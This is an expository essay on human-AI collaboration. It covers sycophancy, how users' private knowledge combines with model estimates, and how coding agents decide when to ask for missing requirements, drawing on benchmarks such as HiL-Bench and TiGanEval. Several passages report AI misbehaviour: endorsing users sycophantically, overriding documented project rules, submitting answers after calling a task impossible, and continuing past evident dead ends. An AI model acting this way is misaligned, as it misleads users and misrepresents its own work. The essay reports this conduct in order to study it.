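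This is a good argument against challenging what users report seeing, hearing and feeling, but a weaker one against challenging what they say about other people's motives. "She was planning to sack me" is a claim about the manager as well as the user, and if the assistant agrees, it is judging someone it hasn't heard from. It can decline to agree without doubting anything the user saw.

Agreeing can also harm the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), by the same group that made ELEPHANT, reports experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real past conflict with an AI. When the AI endorsed what people had done, they became less likely to take responsibility or apologise. People often prefer models that agree with them, so their satisfaction with a reply doesn't show that it helped.

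Still, Cheng and colleagues go too far in another part of ELEPHANT, which tests models on 3,777 statements from an advice forum, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The test penalizes models for leaving the assumption unchallenged, which they did 86% of the time. But the person may well be right about their partner, and neither the model nor the researchers can tell. Cheng and colleagues themselves suggest a better response, asking what the belief is based on. For example, a model could ask someone who says "I really think I can do this job" about their qualifications.

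The receptionist's assistant could ask, "Has she said or done anything else that makes you think so?" If the user replies that the manager has given them two written warnings, the inference is much stronger, and the assistant should say so. If there is nothing else, the user may notice how much they had concluded from one advert.

Asking how the other person might see it would be a poor response to some accounts. If a user says that a manager has hit them, the question could discourage them from getting help. The assistant can instead advise them to get somewhere safe and tell someone. That advice is sound even if the account is incomplete, so the assistant doesn't need to judge the manager before giving it.

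An assistant should also concede when the user turns out to be right. Anthropic tells Claude not to treat a reasonable disagreement as a sign that the user has lost touch with reality. If the receptionist rereads the contract and confirms that it says six months, the assistant has no reason to raise the point again.

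## Combining a user's private information with a model's estimate

Users often ask an assistant to estimate things like how long a delivery will take or what a house will sell for. The assistant can base its estimate on past cases, but the user may know something about the present case that the assistant doesn't. Someone then has to decide how much to adjust the estimate to account for that information.

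### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the formula probably included none, and the formula therefore couldn't account for them.

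Meehl thought people should rarely overrule formulas. He argued in his book that formulas generally predict at least as well as clinicians. In 1989, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make more bad corrections than good ones.

For example, suppose the formula is right on 80% of evenings, and an observer overrules it on 100 evenings out of 1,000. On ten of those, the man has a broken leg or something equally decisive, and the formula is wrong. On the other 90, the observer has a worthless reason, such as the man looking tired at lunch, so the formula is still right on 72 and wrong on 18. In total, the observer corrects 28 mistakes and makes 72 new ones.

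### What private information adds

In the notation of Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Y is the outcome, X is the set of facts the model uses, and Z is the set of facts that affect the outcome but aren't available to the model. The user may know some of Z. If we measure a prediction by its squared error, the most that knowing Z can improve it on average is

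Gain = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]

Here Var(Y | X) is how much the outcome still varies among cases that look the same to the model.

Suppose a shop owner is expecting a delivery, and a bridge on the route is closed one time in ten, which adds six days. If the model has no information about the bridge, learning from the owner whether it is closed reduces the average squared error of the model's estimate by 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 3.24. Suppose the model then gets a traffic feed that shows a jam on one day in ten, and the bridge is closed on 80% of the days with a jam and 2.2% of the others. The model can now anticipate most closures, so the same knowledge from the owner reduces the error by only about 1.28, because more of it overlaps with what the model already has.

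Two sources that rely on different evidence can be more informative together than either is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from one of them, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If they rely on different evidence and both raise an alarm, the chance is 83%. Researchers call it "complementarity" when a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone.

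### Averaging instead of adjusting

Suppose the model has no traffic feed and predicts delivery in 10 days. The owner knows that the bridge is closed, which adds six days, so the best prediction is 16. People often average their own figure with the model's, as if the two were competing opinions. That gives 13, which includes only half of the delay. The model's 10 isn't evidence against the delay, because the model had no information about the bridge.

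Averaging can also move people too far from the model's estimate. If the bridge is open and the owner only has a hunch that the delivery will take 14 days, averaging that with the model's 10 gives 12, though the owner has no good reason to depart from 10.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting, in which people give an algorithm's estimate the same weight whether or not they know something useful themselves. As a result, they follow the algorithm too closely when they have useful information and not closely enough when they don't. In an online experiment where participants used an algorithm to help predict demand for 20 products, this habit increased their errors by 20% to 61%.

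When participants could see which features the algorithm used, their errors fell by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In another experiment, the researchers reduced errors by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's estimate only for their private information. An owner who followed this advice would ask what they know that the model doesn't, and how many days it adds, instead of making a separate forecast.

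An assistant can ask a user how much to adjust a model's forecast for information the model hasn't used, instead of asking for the user's own forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this method for prediction algorithms and proves, in simplified models, that it gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. An owner who forecasts the whole delivery has to guess at loading times and driving distances, which the model probably predicts better. If those guesses are typically off by four days and the guess about the bridge is off by one, a complete forecast includes both errors, while an adjustment includes only the error about the bridge.

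### Counting the same evidence twice

Adjusting a model's estimate for the user's information makes it worse if the estimate already accounts for that information. Suppose the model's data included a notice about the bridge, and its estimate of 10 days includes four for the normal journey and six for the detour. An owner who adds another six days will expect the delivery in 16 days, when the correct estimate was 10.

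Correlation neglect means treating sources as independent when they share evidence. The economists Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found it among radiologists, according to their abstract, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and didn't allow for the correlation between the two. The economists concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

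Amin and colleagues worked out when correlation neglect does enough harm to cancel the benefit of AI advice. In their model, the world contains many small, independent clues. The person's estimate is the average of the clues they have, and the AI's estimate is the average of its own. The overlap is

λ = (the AI's clues that the person already has) / (all the AI's clues)

The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, so a more accurate estimate has a higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of background knowledge, τ_H that of the person's estimate, τ_A that of the AI's, and T the sum of all three. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

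1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The term 1/T would be the error if the sources were independent, and the rest is the error added by their overlap. If λ is above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because it mostly repeats what they know and makes them too sure of it.

The table applies these formulas to a person whose own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge. It shows which arrangement has the smallest error, depending on how precise the AI's estimate is relative to the person's.

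| Overlap | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never best | Always best | Never best |
| 25% | Never best | Best up to 2.6 times as precise | Best above 2.6 times |
| 50% | Never best | Best up to 1.4 times | Best above 1.4 times |
| 67% | Best below 0.67 times | Best from 0.67 to 1.1 times | Best above 1.1 times |
| 85% | Best if the AI is less precise | Never best | Best if the AI is more precise |

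Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually do best. But this requires some overlap between what the user knows and what the AI knows. When the user's facts are entirely private, as in the top row, combining them with the AI's estimate is best however good the AI becomes.

They also argue that the overlap in a given field stays about the same as models improve, as long as the models draw on the same kinds of data. A new source of data can change it, as the traffic feed did for the shop owner. An assistant with access to someone's email and calendar would probably share more of that person's knowledge than one without. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real setting using this model, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

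### When the user doesn't know how good the estimate is

These calculations assume users know how accurate the AI is. Users seldom know this, because models change often and a user's question may be unlike anything the model has been tested on. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a user who doesn't know an AI's accuracy can still be sure of benefiting from its estimate.

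They found that two conditions are enough. The AI's estimate must have a minimum correlation with the truth, and its errors must not be positively correlated with the person's, so when the person guesses too high, the AI shouldn't tend to guess too high as well. The person can then look at how far the AI's estimate differs from what they would have expected given their own, and adjust their own estimate a little in that direction.

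If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a benefit only when

γ < δ × Var(H | Y) / Var(H)

Here H is the person's estimate, Y is the truth, γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. The fraction is the share of variation in the person's estimates that is due to error. So the more the AI repeats the person's mistakes, the better the AI's estimates have to be, or the worse the person's have to be.

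Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with forecasts by people. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Adding the AI's forecasts with Byun and Wilder's cautious method didn't improve on statistically calibrated human forecasts. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and adding the AI's forecasts reduced the error by about 3%.

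Another test used prompts meant to make the AI's mistakes differ from people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation between their errors negative. In that case, the model had to reason against the expected answer when forecasting the results of social science experiments. Its error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but because it made different mistakes from people, combining its forecasts with the human ones now reduced the error by 6%.

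People and models forecasting public events draw on much the same news and statistics, so their similar mistakes aren't surprising. The shop owner and the model have different information, so their errors may well be less correlated. Byun and Wilder's data can't show whether they are, because it doesn't involve facts that only one person knows.

### Measuring what each side leaves out

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a way to measure how much useful information one party has that another's decisions don't reflect. They calculate the best score R that a perfect reasoner could achieve from, say, a model's predictions alone, and then the best score from the predictions together with people's decisions:

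Added value = R(model's predictions and people's decisions) − R(model's predictions)

People's decisions add no value if they only repeat information already in the model's predictions. Reversing the comparison measures how much the predictions add to people's decisions.

They applied this to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using five image models and the radiologists' reports to predict heart problems that blood tests had indicated. Every model provided information that the reports didn't capture, worth at least 20% of the total available information value. The reports also contained information missing from every model. This result probably understates what the radiologists knew, because software had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain".

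People don't always use the information a model adds. In data from an experiment on spotting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. That rose to only about 30% after people saw the AI's predictions, so they would have done much better by copying the AI.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's help. Two AI models were about equally accurate. One used only four easy-to-understand features, such as the year a house was built. The other also used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants, so it could add more to what participants already knew.

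Without any explanation, the model with more information to add reduced people's errors by 6.0 percentage points, and the other model reduced them by 6.3. When highlights marked the features where the model had information that people tended to miss, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points, so the extra information helped only when people could see where it was. The AI had the extra information in this experiment, so the results don't show whether similar highlighting would help people use their own information.

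### Reminding people what the model lacks

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though they tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that explanations of the AI's output didn't significantly improve decisions.

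Guo, Ustun and Hullman give a reason to expect little from many explanations. An explanation calculated from a model's inputs and prediction contains no new information about the outcome, so a perfect reasoner who already had the inputs would gain nothing from it. It can still help people notice what they would otherwise miss. But most of the experiments in the meta-analysis weren't designed around facts that only the person had.

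Holstein and colleagues had 664 people predict the prices of 24 houses in one US town with the help of a model. Participants saw eight features of each house, but the model lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Including them would have raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 81%. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses, but not after the last 12.

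One group received no prompts about what the model lacked. Another read about the missing features once, at the start, and a third group also saw a reminder with every house. On the last 12 houses, participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by the following amounts:

| Prompts | Average improvement over the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
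| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy compared with no prompts. The single prompt made people with less experience of looking at houses less accurate, perhaps because they knew something was missing but not how much to adjust for it. The repeated reminders did change how people made their predictions. Experienced participants relied more on a combination of the model and the missing features, whereas without the reminders they had often relied on their own judgment. One of them, who had read only the single prompt, said the model's predictions didn't help at all, especially as they were missing information.

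This seems to conflict with the 25% improvement that Balakrishnan and colleagues got by showing people which features an algorithm used. One likely reason is that Holstein's task was easy to learn without help. It had only eight features, and even the group without prompts learned from feedback on the first 12 houses that bathrooms and materials mattered. Someone using an assistant rarely gets a dozen practice rounds on the same problem, so a reminder might be more useful to them.

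A more recent result suggests dividing the work instead of combining estimates. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its predictions. Under this division, showing people the predictions added almost nothing. When people gave the AI too little weight, they did so mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, not because they doubted the AI.

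Sending cases to a person only when the model is unsure would work badly in "broken-leg" cases, where the person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. For example, a model can be very confident that a delivery will take 10 days because nothing in its data suggests that a bridge on the route is closed. The case would then never reach the only person who knows about the closure. The policy suits fact-checking better because the AI and the person can often consult the same sources.

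### Saying which facts the estimate used

An assistant that gives an estimate should therefore say which facts went into it, so that the user can adjust for the rest. For example:

"I expect the delivery in about 10 days, based on the distance and this supplier's last 40 deliveries. I haven't seen anything about road closures or strikes, but if you tell me about any, I'll allow for them."

The clue model shows why this helps. Suppose a user and an assistant each have ten equally good clues, five of which they share. A perfect reasoner who knows only that half the clues are shared gains as much from the assistant's estimate as from 3.3 new clues. One who knows which five are shared can subtract them and gain all five of the assistant's other clues. Real users won't do this arithmetic, but an owner who is told whether the estimate includes road closures knows whether to add the detour.

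The model's estimate often already includes part of the user's information. If the bridge closed a month ago, the supplier's most recent deliveries were already late, and the average reflects some of the delay. The owner can't easily tell how much, but an assistant with the delivery records can leave out those deliveries and then add the detour. It is usually better for the user to supply the fact and the assistant to redo the estimate, because the user knows more about the local situation and the assistant is often the better analyst. The owner is a good source on whether the bridge is closed, but "six days" is partly an inference, which the assistant can check against the length of the detour.

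Listing the facts is easiest when the estimate comes from a calculation or from files the assistant has just read. A language model that produces "about 10 days" from its general training can't identify the cases behind that number. The assistant should say that the figure is a rough guess about typical deliveries, so the owner knows it isn't based on anything specific to this route.

Users may also draw conclusions from which facts an assistant mentions. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that chooses which facts to show someone. The best selection for people who consider why it chose those facts is more complicated, and may confuse people who take the facts at face value. An owner who reads that the estimate doesn't allow for strikes might wonder whether one is likely. An assistant could reduce this risk by mentioning only gaps that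 often matter for deliveries, and by saying when it has no particular reason to expect a problem.

Inviting users to adjust an estimate also encourages them to see too many exceptions, or "broken legs". Suppose the owner wants to add three days because the supplier sounded stressed on the phone. The supplier was probably stressed before some of the last 40 deliveries too, so the 10-day estimate already partly accounts for it. The assistant can point this out and leave the estimate at 10 days. But it should change the estimate for a closed bridge if none of those deliveries had to go around one.

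## Coding assistants and the codebases they cannot fully see

A coding agent can often check much of what a programmer says against the code, whereas an assistant estimating a delivery time usually has to take the shop owner's word that a bridge is closed. But a codebase, meaning all the files that make up a program, leaves out a good deal that affects how the program should change. The agent has to work out which questions it can answer from the files and which only a person can answer.

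### What the files contain and what they leave out

A coding agent can usually open every file in the repository. It can also run the tests and read the version history, which records who changed each line and when, often with a short note about why. If a user's description of what the code currently contains conflicts with the files, the agent should believe the files.

Other facts aren't written down anywhere. A team may have agreed over lunch never to release anything on a Friday. A strange two-second delay in the code may be there because one customer's old printer needs it, but if nobody left a comment, the agent can't see that reason. Programs often run on servers that the agent can't reach, with settings that aren't in the repository.

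Some unwritten conventions can be inferred from the code. If forty functions report errors in the same way, a new one probably should too. Agents often miss such conventions. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks in one test on a basic measure, but only 15.9% once the scoring also covered taste and design preferences. Claude Fable 5 scored lower on the basic measure, at 46.5%, but higher on the stricter one, at 29.1%. Taste is partly a matter of opinion, though, and the stricter score depends on an automated judge.

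Users can also be wrong about their own code. A programmer may describe a file as it was three years ago, or notice a real problem but misjudge its cause. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks for code that retries the payment, but the logs show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying would charge customers twice.

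An agent should therefore start by searching the files, running the tests and reading the history, then infer what it can about the code's conventions and purposes. It should ask the user about what is still unclear only if the answer would change the code, and it should ask any questions about the goal of a long task early.

Liu and colleagues provide some support for this order. They examined 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first request left out something necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. Looking carefully at the project might therefore have saved users from making about half of these additions, but the rest had to come from them.

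### A function with three callers

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Delete the old date formatter. Nothing uses it any more." The agent searches the repository and finds three places where other code calls the function. Deleting it may break the program, but telling the user they are wrong may also be a mistake, because "nothing uses it" could mean that the code calling it no longer runs.

The agent reads the three callers. The first is a test of the formatter, which can be deleted along with the formatter. The second is an old orders page, and the version history shows that someone replaced it last year and removed every link to it. The third is a script that exports invoices for an accountant. Nothing in the repository starts it, but a person might run it by hand, or a server might run it every night on a schedule stored elsewhere.

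The agent can infer that the test and the orders page are probably no obstacle. It can't settle the export script by looking, so it might write:

"The formatter still has three callers. One is its own test, and one is the old orders page, which nothing links to. The third is the invoice export, and I can't see whether anyone still runs that. If they do, I'll switch it to the new formatter before I delete the old one. If not, I can delete the export too."

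The agent can learn which code calls the function more reliably from the repository than from the user, but the user is more likely to know whether the accountant still wants the invoices. The user may reply that the export stopped in March, or may have forgotten that it existed. If they need to ask the accountant, the agent can switch the export to the new formatter without waiting for the answer, since the change is safe whether or not anyone runs the export.

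But if the agent finds no callers and the user says, "Leave it alone, the billing team needs it," the agent should leave the function in place. Finding no callers proves much less than finding one. The billing team's code may be in another repository, and some programs assemble a function's name while they are running, so a text search wouldn't find the call.

Agents sometimes believe the user over the evidence, but in one audit of failed attempts they more often used the evidence badly. Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a test of 64 tasks in which a simulated user doesn't know some of the requirements or is mistaken about them, but the project contains enough evidence to work them out. In 10 of the 100 failed attempts they audited, the agent acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with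 one of its own, and in 21 it ran a check that revealed the fault but never fixed it.

When the request listed every requirement, GPT-5.6 Sol met them all on 64% of the tasks, compared with 11% when the user gave a partial request. The success rates of the other seven leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Having the agent write a plan first didn't help any of the three models Liu and colleagues tried it with.

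### Gaps that only a person can fill

In TiGanEval, a careful agent can find everything that is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the agent has to ask. Half of its 300 tasks involve changing a real codebase, and the other half involve writing a database query to answer a question.

Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in these tasks, usually three to five per task. Of these gaps, 42% are missing facts, such as how quick a stop must be in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as one requirement that gives administrators a special privilege and another that denies it.

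The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. Another model compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, the agent receives only "irrelevant question".

Many of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 normally asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 11% when it could read the request and ask questions but not open the database. This is another reason to look before asking, since an agent that hasn't seen the data may not know that seven columns have names like "rating".

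Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions each resolve a different gap, and the rest resolve none. The agent's recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%. The measure therefore penalises an agent for asking needless questions as well as for guessing silently.

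The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first when it was given all the missing facts and then when it had to decide whether to ask for them.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when deciding whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
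| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
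| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The best result was Claude's on the database tasks, and even that was less than half of what the same model achieved with full information. All four models did worse on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that an agent can fill in almost any missing detail of a software task with a plausible default from general engineering practice, so it doesn't notice that it is guessing. A phrase like "overcrowded school" has no standard definition, so the missing information is easier to notice.

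### How the agents failed

Trinh and colleagues had a model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and confidently acted on false beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column that, according to the documentation, didn't exist in the database. In another, the model was asked for mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind.

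Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant. When it could ask questions, it was less likely to stall, but it then often used the wrong tables or columns. Claude explored much more than the others, using up to five times as many tokens, and sometimes failed to take the final step.

Claude also sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this for 45% of one class of its failures (9 of 20 runs) and conclude that Claude can detect uncertainty without acting on it. But in those 20 runs, the agent had no way to ask anyone. When it could ask, it still did this in 8 of 20 runs, which fits their conclusion, though the sample is small.

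*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) has more data on a similar problem, from tests that gave coding agents faults they couldn't get past. In 98.6% of runs, the agents collected enough evidence to recognise this, after seven or eight steps on average, but they usually carried on. Some models stopped much sooner when they had a tool for handing the problem to a person. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol made between two and four further calls after they had enough evidence, down from 10 or 11. The tool also created a risk that agents would hand over faults they could have fixed.

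### Training an agent to ask

To test whether training could improve these decisions, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model. It gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it also received up to one point, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about. Without this bonus, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. The bonus lowers that threshold.

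The trained model asked more relevant questions, resolved more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned a general skill of recognising what it can't resolve alone. That may be right, but they tested it on only 30 tasks of each kind. Because every task contained several gaps, the results also don't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when nothing was missing.

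Newer models do much better on this test. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* gave 79.7% to Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3% to Claude Fable 5.2 and 65.3% to GPT-6 Astra. These figures appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model solved within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the same leaderboard, so the best score has roughly doubled since then. (Opus 4.6 scored only 24% overall in the original paper, so something about the set-up has probably changed, and the newer scores shouldn't be compared with the table above.)

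The leaderboard doesn't include the newer models' scores when they are given full information, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better questions and how much from better coding. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public. Even so, a model that solves nearly 80% of these tasks must be asking for most of what it needs, because the tasks are almost impossible without the missing facts.

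### What users leave out

In HiL-Bench, annotators chose what to remove. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead studied naturally occurring gaps in SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks based on issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects. They classified the information missing from 112 issues that experts had marked as seriously incomplete, and a single issue could lack several types.

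| Missing information | Share of issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the error | 65% | The error message, or where the program crashed |
| How to implement the change | 37% | Which function to modify |
| Expected behaviour | 33% | What the function should return |
| Outside references | 15% | Documentation behind a broken link |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 12% | The command that triggers the bug |
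| Version or environment | 3% | Which version of Python the user has |

(The paper's text gives the figures for error details and expected behaviour the other way round.)

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then removed information from more complete issues, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error details seemed to matter most for success, and expected behaviour seemed to matter rather less, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank them.

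*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 first requests that people typed into coding agents, taken from SWE-chat. In 88% of them, the user described a problem or a wanted feature and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of the tasks in two versions of SWE-bench were that brief. The researchers shortened 381 SWE-bench tasks to match the real requests, then gave seven models both the original and the shortened tasks. Success rates were 6.4 percentage points lower on average with the shortened tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's, for example, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%.

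For bug fixes, Kim and colleagues found that stating what the program should do instead added about 8 points, while steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. They never removed the description of the failure, including any error message, which may explain why their findings seem to differ from those of Vijayvargiya and colleagues about which information matters. Both results are compatible with agents needing to know first what went wrong and then what should have happened.

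"What should it do instead?" is therefore a good question to ask about many bugs, and users can nearly always answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues contrast an easy question, "What URL appears in the error message?", with "What internal error handling logic failed?", which most users couldn't answer without doing the agent's job. They trained a small model to generate useful questions that users can probably answer. With its questions, an agent solved 36.8% of incomplete issues, about the same as with GPT-5's questions, and the user had to answer three questions instead of five.

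### Choosing better questions

An agent may overlook missing information while writing code, even if it could otherwise detect it. *Ask or Assume* (2026) therefore uses one agent to look for gaps and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised success on incomplete SWE-bench tasks from 61.2% to 69.4%.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs programs to decide whether a question is worth asking. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts customers by surname. The method first lists possible questions, such as whether capital letters matter and which sorting procedure to use, and writes two plausible answers to each. It drops any question that is irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on each answer, then runs all six on the same inputs.

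If capital letters matter, many programs will put "de Souza" after "Young"; if they don't, the name will come before "Evans". The two groups of programs produce different lists, so the question is still worth asking. Two sorting procedures would normally produce the same list, so the agent shouldn't ask the user to choose between them. Requiring at least two of the three programs in a group to agree makes it less likely that a stray bug will be mistaken for a real difference. The agent is comparing possible situations, as with the traveller's missed connection, but here it can test the consequences instead of imagining them.

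Fang and colleagues tested the method on small programming problems, some of them fully specified. Its F1 score averaged 41.2% across four models, compared with 27.3% for the approach in *Ask or Assume*. It still missed about 60% of the questions on the benchmark's list, and more than half of the questions it asked weren't on the list. It would also be harder to use in a large codebase, where writing and running six versions of a change for every possible question could take a long time. Some questions, such as whether the accountant still needs the invoice export, don't affect a program's output.

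### Longer conversations with simulated clients

Real users often reveal what they want a little at a time, after seeing what the agent has done. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 75 tasks and a simulated user who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and then adds requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when the user revealed them in conversation. GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% and 24.7%, respectively.

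Silent guesses seem to explain only a small part of this drop. Raghavendra and colleagues examined 287 failures, some of which had several causes. About a third of the causes were ordinary coding mistakes. Another third were requirements that the user had stated and the agent had forgotten, so an agent can ask good questions and still fail because it forgets the answers. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, which was a fault in the test.

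In *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to ask all their questions before writing any code. The 100 tasks are based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them from the client's first request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed about 60% of the gap between having only the first request and having the complete requirements. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking.

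These are new programs, so the agents had no existing code written for reasons they couldn't see. They also had instructions to ask about important details, so the test measures how well they ask more than whether they notice the need to ask.

### Do planted gaps exaggerate the problem?

These benchmarks, especially HiL-Bench, may make agents look worse than they are in ordinary work. HiL-Bench's annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, and any whose answer was in the files. They also removed the earlier version history so that agents couldn't search it for clues, and they kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions almost always failed it. The benchmark therefore leaves out cases where looking and inferring would have been enough.

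The scoring adds to the effect, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolves each of four independent gaps 80% of the time will resolve all four only 41% of the time. In real work, a program that meets three of four requirements may need only a quick correction. A real colleague would also usually offer some help with a vague question instead of calling it irrelevant.

RealSWE supports the objection. Kim and colleagues used requests as sparse as real ones and found a loss of 6.4 points, compared with 51 and 60 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in HiL-Bench. But the loss may be larger in many workplaces. The RealSWE tasks came from well-known open-source projects, which tend to discuss their decisions in public, whereas a company's reasons may exist only in a few employees' memories. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models or let any model ask questions.

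The objection is right that a 60-point drop does not predict how often an agent will fail at someone's job. HiL-Bench is more useful for comparing how well different agents ask when they have to. Its simulated colleague answers immediately and is never wrong, so asking it is easier than asking a real user, such as the one who has forgotten about the invoice export.

### Evidence from developers at work

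In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

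METR named five likely causes of the slowdown, including that the AI lacked the developers' tacit knowledge of their repositories. This is plausible, because the developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew well. But the trial didn't vary the causes separately, so the AI's frequent mistakes or the developers' excessive optimism about it could explain much of the slowdown.

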